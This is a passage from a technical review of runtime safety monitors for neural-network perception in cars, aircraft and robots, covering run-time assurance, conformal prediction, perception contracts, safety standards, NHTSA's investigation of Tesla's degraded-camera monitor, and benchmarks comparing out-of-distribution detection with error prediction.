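Every state in $R$ is safe, and from each one some command keeps the machine in $R$. For the robot and a stationary obstacle, $R$ contains the states in which the robot can still brake in time. The monitor can calculate which state the complex controller's next command would lead to and switch to the backup if that state is outside $R$. This works if the backup always gives a command that keeps the machine in $R$. Engineers usually need a margin for measurement errors and delays, but a wide margin makes the backup take over when there is no danger.

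*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* presents a monitoring architecture for aerospace, where available methods for verifying neural networks often give only weak guarantees. The test case is a system that uses a neural network to track a centreline. The architecture combines statistical analysis with a tool called R2U2, which checks temporal and probabilistic conditions as the system runs. A temporal condition might, for example, require the aircraft to return to the line within three seconds of drifting a metre away. One wrong estimate from the network wouldn't violate that condition if the aircraft corrected its course in time.

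### Rules that depend on recognition

These guarantees hold only if the monitor receives the machine's true state. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors often use the perception system's estimate of that state without checking it. When a neural network produces that estimate, the monitor may apply a correct rule to wrong information.

A separate sensor solves the problem only for some rules. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner can measure the distance to each object, but its signal doesn't contain enough information to tell a pedestrian from a vehicle. If the system stops for everything, the car becomes much less useful. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs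 about 63 metres to stop. A normal two-second gap to the vehicle ahead is about 56 metres, so a monitor that treated that vehicle as a stationary obstacle would brake in ordinary traffic.

A monitor could solve part of this problem without recognising objects. Repeated distance measurements show how fast an object is moving, so the monitor could allow for the speed of the vehicle ahead. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a post beside the road are both stationary, and only the pedestrian may step out. Distinguishing them in the camera image takes another neural network, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

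The approach is therefore strongest when the hazard depends on a quantity that a simple sensor can measure, which is true of the rule "do not hit a solid object" but not of "give way to pedestrians".

### Predicting a breach of the rule

Some recent monitors still check the safety rule but use statistics to handle uncertainty about the future. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) object to monitoring for unfamiliar inputs because an out-of-distribution (OOD) input doesn't necessarily lead to a safety violation. Their monitor predicts the machine's path and checks whether it would break the rule.

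They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Suppose a car must stay at least $d_{\min}$ from every obstacle for the next $H$ steps. If $d_{t+k}$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle $k$ steps from now, a standard score for the rule is

$$\rho = \min_{1 \leq k \leq H} \left(d_{t+k} - d_{\min}\right)$$

A positive $\rho$ is the smallest margin by which the car keeps the rule, and a negative $\rho$ means the car breaks it. The monitor can only compute a predicted score, $\hat{\rho}$, so it subtracts an allowance $q$ for prediction error and raises an alarm when $\hat{\rho} - q < 0$.

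Conformal prediction is a way to choose $q$ from past errors. To be right 95% of the time, the monitor picks a value large enough to have covered about 95% of them. That stops working if conditions change and the errors grow. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting the allowance. In the standard version, the builder sets a target miss rate $\alpha$, and the monitor uses a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after each prediction:

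$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\left(\alpha - e_t\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger allowance. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance at one miss for every 19 successes, so over time the miss rate settles at 5%. Lin and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds however much the data change, which isn't true of the two other kinds of conformal prediction they compared.

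Large allowances cause false alarms, so the monitor also keeps retraining its predictor during use, because better predictions need smaller allowances. Lin and colleagues tested the method on a small-scale F1Tenth racing car avoiding stationary obstacles and on a race car among several moving obstacles. They report that it predicted collisions with high recall and in good time, lost less precision than it would have without retraining, and outperformed the alternatives in unfamiliar conditions.

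The guarantee applies to the average over a long run, so misses could cluster just after conditions change, before the allowance has grown, and that may be the most dangerous moment. The monitor also depends on perception to detect obstacles. If perception has missed a pedestrian, the predicted path can look clear.

### Acting on the worst plausible state

Miao and colleagues deal with wrong perception more directly. Rather than accepting or rejecting the network's output, their method works out which true states could have produced it and makes the controller act on the most dangerous of them.

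The method builds on a perception contract, $M(x)$, which is the set of outputs that the network might give when the true state is $x$. The contract has to satisfy two conditions. It must include everything the network actually outputs under a chosen range of conditions, and the controller must keep the machine inside $R$ whichever of those outputs it receives. Engineers can use such a contract before release, when they know the true state. In use they know only the output $y$, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract:

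$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

Suppose tests show that in rain and fog the network's distance estimates can be up to 20% too low or too high. If the network puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 25 metres (30 is 20% more than 25) to 37.5 metres (30 is 20% less than 37.5). The controller acts as if the vehicle were 25 metres away. If every distance in this range is safe, the method changes nothing.

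Real networks have no such neat error limits, so Miao and colleagues estimate the set from data with a Bayesian neural network, which represents its uncertainty instead of giving a single answer. They tested the method in simulation on cruise-control systems that used one network to find vehicles and another to find lanes. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system broke a safety rule, the corrected system stayed safe in 33. In those scenarios the car took 2.8% longer on average to complete its task, so it wasn't staying safe just by stopping.

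They suggest that the other 12 failed because the estimated sets didn't always contain the true state. Experts also have to choose in advance which environmental factors matter, and an estimate based on rain and fog may be too narrow for dust. Missed vehicles are even harder to account for. In one of their simulated scenes, the detector missed a nearby vehicle. If that can happen in fog, the output "no vehicle" is compatible with both an empty road and a car just ahead. A set that allowed for the hidden car would make the system slow down on empty foggy roads too, though a careful human driver would do the same.

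### What practitioners find difficult

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in cars and telecommunications. The interviewees included developers, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers with industry experience.

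Conventional safety analysis breaks a program into parts and traces how a fault in one could spread to the others. Four of the ten said they couldn't do this because they saw only the network's inputs and outputs. When a car behaved incorrectly, one of them couldn't tell whether the cause was a wrong classification, a bad plan or a fault in carrying it out. This was partly for commercial reasons, as the supplier wouldn't share the details.

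Five interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. The link between a network's confidence and its correctness was especially unclear. One said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Three were also unsure about the design domain. For example, a requirement to collect data in "varying weather conditions" does not specify how much of the data should show snow.

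Cars have little spare computing power, and a monitor that uses too much can delay the functions it protects. One interviewee suggested running the monitor on a separate device. The same person said that a second check on detections improved safety but also blocked some correct ones.

Companies often can't make a safety case for the network itself, so they base it on a conventional monitor. One interviewee objected that this moves the safety "from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both. Engineers must also show that the network can't interfere with the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are across the industry, but they do show that a readable rule can still be hard to choose and implement.

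### What standards and regulators expect

Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, sets targets for how often hardware may fail but no failure rates for software. For software, it prescribes a development process, which suits a program that engineers write from a specification better than one that learns from examples.

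ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, either because they don't perform well enough in some situation, such as when the sun dazzles a working camera, or because people misuse them in a foreseeable way. Under this standard, manufacturers identify hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and reduce both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for new hazards after release.

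ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Most monitors in the research literature cover a narrower range of problems and seldom deal with hardware.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives the most direct guidance on monitors in aviation. Under this guidance, applicants should design the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD and its outputs within the limits of acceptable performance, and to inform users when they don't. Because the input check covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, an applicant would need some of the methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in addition to simple limits on position or weather.

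None of these documents sets a minimum share of failures that a monitor must catch. The manufacturer has to argue that its monitor is good enough for the hazards of its own system.

### Tesla's monitor for degraded cameras

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether one widely used monitor, the degradation detection system in Tesla's FSD software, was good enough. NHTSA estimates that the investigation, EA26002, covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary phase, as it now includes newer model years. It still concerns the nine crashes described earlier, one of them fatal.

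NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as glare, fog or dust, that the car can't clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The agency's documents don't explain how Tesla's monitor recognises reduced visibility. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the training set sizes and classification thresholds of two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that at least part of the monitor is a trained classifier, so it may have blind spots of its own.

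It is also unclear what limits the monitor was supposed to enforce. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain public statements including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and one by the company that the software could drive in a whiteout. These are promotional posts, and Tesla may have stricter limits internally. NHTSA has also asked which conditions the software can recognise, which ones make it hand over control, and which ones it can't recognise.

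In run-time assurance terms, the driver is Tesla's backup controller and the alert is the switch. According to the letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the monitor detected as many problems as before, a driver might be less likely to notice the alert. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on safety. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest to the agency that drivers may not have known the software had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene.

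The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. NHTSA records that Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of that crash. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said publicly in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem of glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and whether the change would have helped in each crash.

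To calculate how often the monitor fails, NHTSA would need to know how often visibility was too poor for the software and how often the monitor detected this. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of true and false positives and negatives, and whether efforts to reduce unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards. The crash count may be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes.

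Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, alert thresholds and the effects of reducing false alarms. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation since then. When it opened this phase in March, it also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

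## Whether unfamiliarity is a good sign of error

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and monitors for errors often compute the same scores, but their designers disagree about what the scores should predict. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) states the premise behind monitoring for unfamiliar inputs, which is that engineers can trust a classifier only on inputs from the training distribution. If so, a monitor that rejects all other inputs discards only predictions that engineers could not have trusted.

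The dispute concerns two overlapping regions of the input space. The region $D_{ID}$ contains the familiar, or in-distribution, inputs, and the network's scope, $D_f$, contains the inputs it handles correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts everything in $D_{ID}$ and rejects everything outside it, whether or not the network is right.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
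| Familiar input | accepts a good output | accepts an error (residual hazard) |
| Unfamiliar input | rejects a good output (availability cost) | rejects an error (safety gain) |

The detector makes the wrong decision in two of the four cells. It accepts the network's errors on ordinary photographs, which makes the system less safe, and rejects its correct answers on unfamiliar ones, which makes the system less useful.

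Robots often cope with unfamiliar inputs. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They ran it on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, including a moved camera, different lighting and a new layout of objects. The robot succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs. It failed in 77.5% of the runs with a moved camera, but in only 27.5% of those with a new layout. A monitor that detected these changes perfectly and halted the robot each time would have stopped all 751 successful runs.

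Their actual detector, which examines the first image and the instruction, flagged 1,184 of the runs. About 51% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 21% of the other 216. Unfamiliarity was a sign of failure, but if a monitor had stopped every flagged run, about half of those runs would have succeeded without the intervention. *PREFAIL* (2026), which looks for early signs of failure in robots that lift and place objects, similarly reports that existing monitors for unfamiliar inputs tend to flag runs too confidently near the start.

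### Testing a perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake for image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as familiar data, and paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Three contained novel images from other collections, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial inputs. They tested the resulting 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, giving 54 scenarios.

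Because they had built the test sets, they knew which images were OOD and could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They checked how many of the network's errors this detector rejected. Even for novelties, its median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of them. Recall was lower for covariate shift and attacks. Precision was always 1 for novelties but dropped considerably for the other two groups, because the network got many of the altered images right.

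A short calculation shows why. Let $r$ be the share of test images that are OOD, and let $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ be the network's error rates on familiar and OOD images. For a perfect OOD detector,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{r\,e_{\text{out}}}{r\,e_{\text{out}} + (1-r)\,e_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_{\text{out}}$$

For novelties, $e_{\text{out}} = 1$, so every rejection is correct. Recall still falls below 1 if the network makes any errors on familiar images. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, an error rate of 7.5% on the familiar ones gives a recall of 0.93.

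Recall can be far lower in deployment, where novelties may be rare. If only one image in a hundred is a novelty and the network is still wrong on 7.5% of the rest, a perfect novelty detector catches about 12% of the errors. A test set with many OOD images makes the detector look more useful than it would be in deployment.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and versions of the last two with ReAct, a technique that caps unusually large activations before the network computes its logits. They scored each monitor in every scenario, once on detecting OOD images and once on detecting errors. The monitors ranked differently on the two tasks. For example, the box monitor had the highest recall of errors but not of OOD images. ReAct's benefits were also clearer for detecting errors.

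Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and error prediction can reward opposite decisions. If a monitor rejects a brightened image of a cat, the rejection counts as correct for OOD detection, but if the network still recognised the cat, it is a false alarm for error prediction. In their work on recognising human actions, Liu and colleagues note that other studies have found that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting failures.

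Guérin and colleagues gave every monitor except the box monitor the threshold with the best F1 score. A builder without labelled failures couldn't choose that threshold, so those monitors may perform worse in use than they did in the comparison.

### Where familiar inputs end

For covariate shift, the decision about which images count as OOD is partly arbitrary. In the brightness test on CIFAR-10 described earlier, the classifier's accuracy was 0.937 on the original photographs and 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Guérin and colleagues used a factor of 3 for their OOD set, but they could equally have chosen 2 or 4.

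The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs at each of the four levels, and the network makes 13,280 errors in total. The table shows how a perfect OOD detector would do with the boundary in three different places.

| Brightness factor where OOD begins | Images rejected | Share of rejections that are errors | Share of all errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
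| 2 | 30,000 | 42% | 95% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 62% | 47% |

The images, the network and its errors are the same in each row. Each detector is perfect by its own definition, yet one misses 5% of the errors and another misses 53%.

Other ways to separate in-distribution from OOD images also have problems. Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that new images almost never fall inside the region spanned by the training images, because images have so many dimensions. On a strict reading of this result, only the training images are clearly in-distribution. Another research group asked two people to label OOD images and kept those on which both agreed, but images that look strange to people aren't necessarily hard for a network. A set of images could also count as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is clear, but it depends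 on the network and applies only to sets, so a monitor can't use it to judge a single image.

Some researchers define OOD so broadly that it includes errors. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a European traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data covers it poorly. A third sign may be in the training data, but the network failed to learn it. Hodge and colleagues count all three as OOD in some sense. Their definition reclassifies the third sign, which would otherwise count as a familiar input that the network gets wrong. A monitor that compares images with the training data would still accept it.

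Novelty has a clearer boundary, although a photograph can be so bright that people would disagree about whether it still shows a dog.

### Why a classifier may not register strangeness

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to show that it would still miss errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that monitors based on a classifier's features or logits can't become perfect OOD detectors, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different source. Distance in feature space measures whether the input produces unusual features, and uncertainty measures how clearly the network favours one of its known classes.

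A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks needs only the features that distinguish those two classes. It does not need to learn what makes a dog different from both, and a dog might share the features that indicate a truck. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks. They trained another network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

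If a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce identical features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. To estimate how often this matters in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained a linear "oracle" on each one's features to separate familiar images from OOD ones. The oracle learned from examples of both, which a real builder wouldn't have. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. On the hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly.

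The name "oracle" is a little too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the feature space. A curved boundary might separate some images that a flat one can't. The shortfall is good evidence that the features overlap, but it doesn't prove that no other method could do better. The result also doesn't apply to monitors that examine the image itself.

A second experiment showed that useful features can exist even when the monitor doesn't identify them. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the directions in feature space for the Mahalanobis score, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, so a builder can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

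Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is uncertain between several reasonable labels. These images are familiar, but scores based on the logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. Energy and two similar scores accepted more than 60%.

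Not all of these results show that the scores are bad at predicting error. If a network is split between "desk" and "laptop" because both are in the picture, an alarm that flags the picture as unfamiliar is mistaken, but the label may well be wrong. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, the scores accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. The model may have judged many of those examples correctly, in which case it was right to accept them. The results on ImageNet-OOD are more worrying because its classes don't overlap with the network's, so every accepted answer is wrong.

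### Larger models and other remedies

More training data and larger models improve detection, but slowly. Among 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unfamiliar images better. The largest model in the oracle tests, trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six detection methods did worse than the oracle. Some models improved suddenly after training on a larger version of ImageNet, but that version contains the ImageNet-OOD images, so they were no longer entirely new to those models.

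Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. The training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The target $u$ gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to spread its confidence evenly over the outliers $x'$. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most novelties, but not of handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with covariate shift. The network had learned to be unsure about images that it might otherwise have recognised.

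Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It was then good at putting bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Ensembles and other methods that look for disagreement between plausible networks have a different problem. With more training data, the plausible networks agree more closely, even though just as many unfamiliar objects exist. When Li and colleagues increased the training data for a simple method of this kind, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

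Even a generative model can be a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, although it seems better suited to the task because it learns how probable each input is. An improbable input is not necessarily likely to come from somewhere else. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although a number near −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. An absurd model centred on −100 rates larger numbers as less probable, and its AUROC is about 0.92. Finding the best rule would require knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar numbers.

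Another option is to stop asking one score to do both jobs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score for familiarity and another for correctness, and accept an output only if both pass their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

The pair can't do worse than either score alone if the tester picks the best thresholds, because a low enough threshold switches its check off. In practice, the builder has to choose both thresholds before seeing the failures. The second score helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) works out the best rejection strategy for a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, and also argues against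 relying on a single uncertainty score.

### Failures that nobody has collected

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that error labels exist only for failures somebody has already collected. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data is too expensive or dangerous to gather. A monitor trained on known errors might miss a new kind of failure that a familiarity check would catch.

This is a good argument against relying on a trained error predictor, but a weaker one against judging monitors by whether they catch errors. A builder can fit a monitor to normal data alone and still test it on the network's wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues did. Tests of OOD detection have the same problem, because somebody has to collect the unfamiliar images too. Failure data may also be easier to get than the reply implies. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*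 (2026) notes that robots often fail during training, and builders could use the data from those failures.

Zhu and colleagues trained their error predictor on the outcomes of runs with all seven kinds of change, then tested it on new tasks with the same seven kinds. To check whether the reply is right, researchers could instead train the predictor on six kinds and test it on the seventh, leaving out each kind in turn, and compare it with a familiarity monitor trained only on normal runs. If the familiarity monitor caught more failures at the same false-alarm rate for most of the seven kinds, the reply would be right for this robot.

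### Right answers by luck

A correct answer on a strange input may be a lucky guess, and rejecting a lucky guess does little harm. Some of the correct answers on very bright CIFAR-10 photographs were probably lucky. Suppose the network either recognises an image or guesses evenly among the ten classes. An accuracy of 0.379 would then mean that it recognised 31% of the photographs and guessed correctly on another 7%. On this crude assumption, fewer than a fifth of its correct answers were luck. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the robot's 751 successes, since each required a long series of suitable movements.

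*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* suggests a way to look for unsupported answers. It breaks the network's activations into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges and markings. A monitor that checked for just 34 of these patterns distinguished images with a runway from images without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. But an image without a runway has no right answer for the network to guess, so this test can't show whether the monitor detects lucky guesses.

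A better test would take the network's right answers on unfamiliar runway images and split them by whether the expected patterns were present. Researchers could then change each image slightly, for example by shifting the viewing angle, and run the network again. Lucky answers should often become wrong, while well-supported ones should mostly stay right. If the answers without the expected patterns failed much more often, that would justify designing a monitor to reject them even when they happened to be right.

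### When errors are fatal

If an error could kill someone, rejecting unfamiliar inputs may be sensible even when the network would get most of them right. Dario and colleagues argue this for their runway detector, since fog and sensor faults are fairly rare. In heavy artificial fog, their check on simple image properties cut the residual hazard from 0.293 to 0.012, but its availability cost was 0.666.

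The check achieved this by rejecting 95% of the foggy images. About 30% of the rejected images were errors, almost the same as the rate for all the foggy images, so the check hardly distinguished bad outputs from good ones. On the ordinary test images, 21% of its rejections were errors, compared with an overall error rate of 20%. The check was far more useful in heavy noise, where it rejected every image and most of the detector's outputs were wrong.

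High stakes alone don't justify treating unfamiliar inputs differently. Chow's rule applies the same limit on the chance of error to all inputs. If that limit is 5%, the rule would reject both foggy and ordinary images, because the runway detector's chance of error exceeds 5% on both.

The argument is stronger when engineers have measured a low error rate on familiar inputs but have not measured the rate on unfamiliar ones, because they then lack evidence that the unfamiliar inputs are safe to accept. To decide whether the caution is worthwhile, they need to estimate the error rate under a range of unfamiliar conditions and compare the harm from those errors with the harm from the fallback, such as an aborted landing. A declared operating limit can settle some cases in advance. When Dario and colleagues define the network's scope, they disregard correct answers on images outside the operational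 design domain, because such images should never reach the network.

### Inputs with no right answer

Novelties remain the strongest case for OOD detection because the network cannot classify them correctly, so rejecting them never discards a correct prediction. In the novelty tests, the perfect detector's only weakness was missing errors on familiar images.

How much that matters depends on how often a deployed system meets unknown objects. Engineers could find out by having people label a random sample of the system's outputs, then counting how many errors involved a class the network couldn't name. If most did, a good novelty detector would remove most of the hazard. Engineers would also need to record how closely the unknown objects resembled known ones, since Li, Sha and colleagues found that familiarity scores added little when the two were similar. The sample would need to include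 outputs the monitor accepted, because a sample of only its alarms would leave out every error it missed.

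## Whether success on one kind of failure carries over to others

If unknown objects cause only some of a system's errors, a novelty detector must also catch the rest to be enough on its own. Developers have often tested their monitors on just one kind of failure, so people who build systems with these monitors have to guess how well they will catch other kinds. Researchers have since tested the same monitors on many kinds of failure, and good results on one kind often haven't carried over to others.

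### Three monitors on 79 test sets

Ferreira and colleagues' 2021 benchmark compared three monitors whose inventors had tested them only on novelties. One learns to rebuild familiar images and rejects those it rebuilds badly. The other two are ODIN and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The 79 test sets covered novelties, attacks, weather and other shifts, noise, and severe sensor faults. Each set mixed clean images with altered copies or with images from another collection, and the monitor had to tell the clean images from the rest.

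The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for eight of these sets, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random.

| Test | Reconstruction monitor | Box monitor | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs among German signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs among German signs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attack on German signs | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attack on CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
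| Heavy snow on German signs | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Heavy snow on CIFAR-10 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Heavy fog on German signs | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog on CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor did very well in heavy snow but worse than random in heavy fog. On CIFAR-10, it was useful in fog but useless in snow. Someone who tested it only on snowy traffic signs might have concluded that it worked in bad weather. Ferreira and colleagues print results for 11 of their 79 test sets, and each of the three monitors did better than the other two on at least three of those 11. Across all 79, ODIN came first most often, but the differences between the monitors weren't statistically significant.

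These results have several weaknesses. The network was a LeNet, a small design from the 1990s with about 100,000 parameters. The researchers had to choose some thresholds themselves because the original papers gave none. They also gave a monitor credit for flagging an altered image even if the network got that image right.

Some of the published figures can't be right. In one row, the reconstruction monitor has no false alarms and finds 71% of its targets, yet its coefficient is 0, which is impossible if the set contained both kinds of image. In another, ODIN flags almost everything, so its precision should be close to the share of targets in the set. The other two monitors' results suggest that share was about 80%, but ODIN's listed precision is 17%.

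Each monitor has the same miss rate in snow and fog, and the two sets share only the clean images, so the researchers probably counted the clean images as the ones to detect. Unless they also swapped the monitors' outputs, the sign of every coefficient is reversed, but the gap between snow and fog is the same size either way.

### FD-Shifts

The FD-Shifts benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues is better evidence because it uses stronger networks and scores monitors on how well they detect the networks' errors. It compares methods from four research communities that had mostly tested their work separately. The test data includes ordinary images, images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths, and images of new classes and of unseen subclasses of known classes.

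In the subclass test on CIFAR-100, the network learns to sort images into broad groups such as large carnivores, but its training data leaves out one member of each group. If bears are left out, a bear photograph is unfamiliar but still has a correct answer, "large carnivore". The table shows three scores computed for a vision transformer, a type of image network. The figures are the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) times 1,000, and lower is better.

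| Test on CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes, similar photographs | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance works best on similar new classes, but on unseen subclasses its average error rate among accepted answers is 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for softmax. A likely reason is that it penalises every image from an unseen subclass, such as bears, including those the network correctly classifies as large carnivores. The maximum logit is the best of the three methods on house numbers and the worst on ordinary images.

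Success on ordinary errors doesn't always carry over either. Deep Gamblers trains a network with an extra option to abstain. On images of tissue from familiar hospitals, its abstention score had an AURC of 4.08, compared with 10.1 for softmax. On tissue from a new hospital, its AURC was 218, compared with 143 for softmax. AURC also depends on the network's accuracy, which this training method changes, so the reversal may not be due entirely to poorer ranking of answers.

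Softmax performed best overall because, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, it was the best or nearly the best method on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes.

### A monitor that almost never did worse than softmax

The strongest contrary evidence comes from CANARY, a monitor that adds a second signal to softmax. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that earlier monitors based on features added little because they mostly measured how clearly an image belongs to one class, which softmax already reflects. CANARY therefore removes that part of the features. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features in the last layer before the logits, $\mu$ is the training average, and the columns of $V$ are the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, what remains is

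$$r(x) = (I - VV^{\top})(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

The monitor measures the distance from $r(x)$ to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then compares this distance with those of correctly classified validation images to get a typicality score, $s_r$, between 0 and 1. A low $s_r$ means that the remainder is unusual for that class. Softmax confidence becomes a score $s_m$ in the same way, and the monitor combines them:

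$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

If $w$ is 0.8, an image with $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.01$ gets a combined score of −1.33, while one with $s_m = 0.3$ and $s_r = 0.5$ gets −1.10. The first image is more suspect, although its softmax confidence is higher.

Shin and Kim chose $w$ using only clean images, then tested five networks on 77 sets of shifted images each, 385 cases in total. CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of them, measured by how far the AURC exceeded the best possible value for that network. Its largest loss was 0.0002 in AUROC. Other feature-based monitors were much less dependable, and one variant of the Mahalanobis distance trailed softmax by 0.438 in its worst case.

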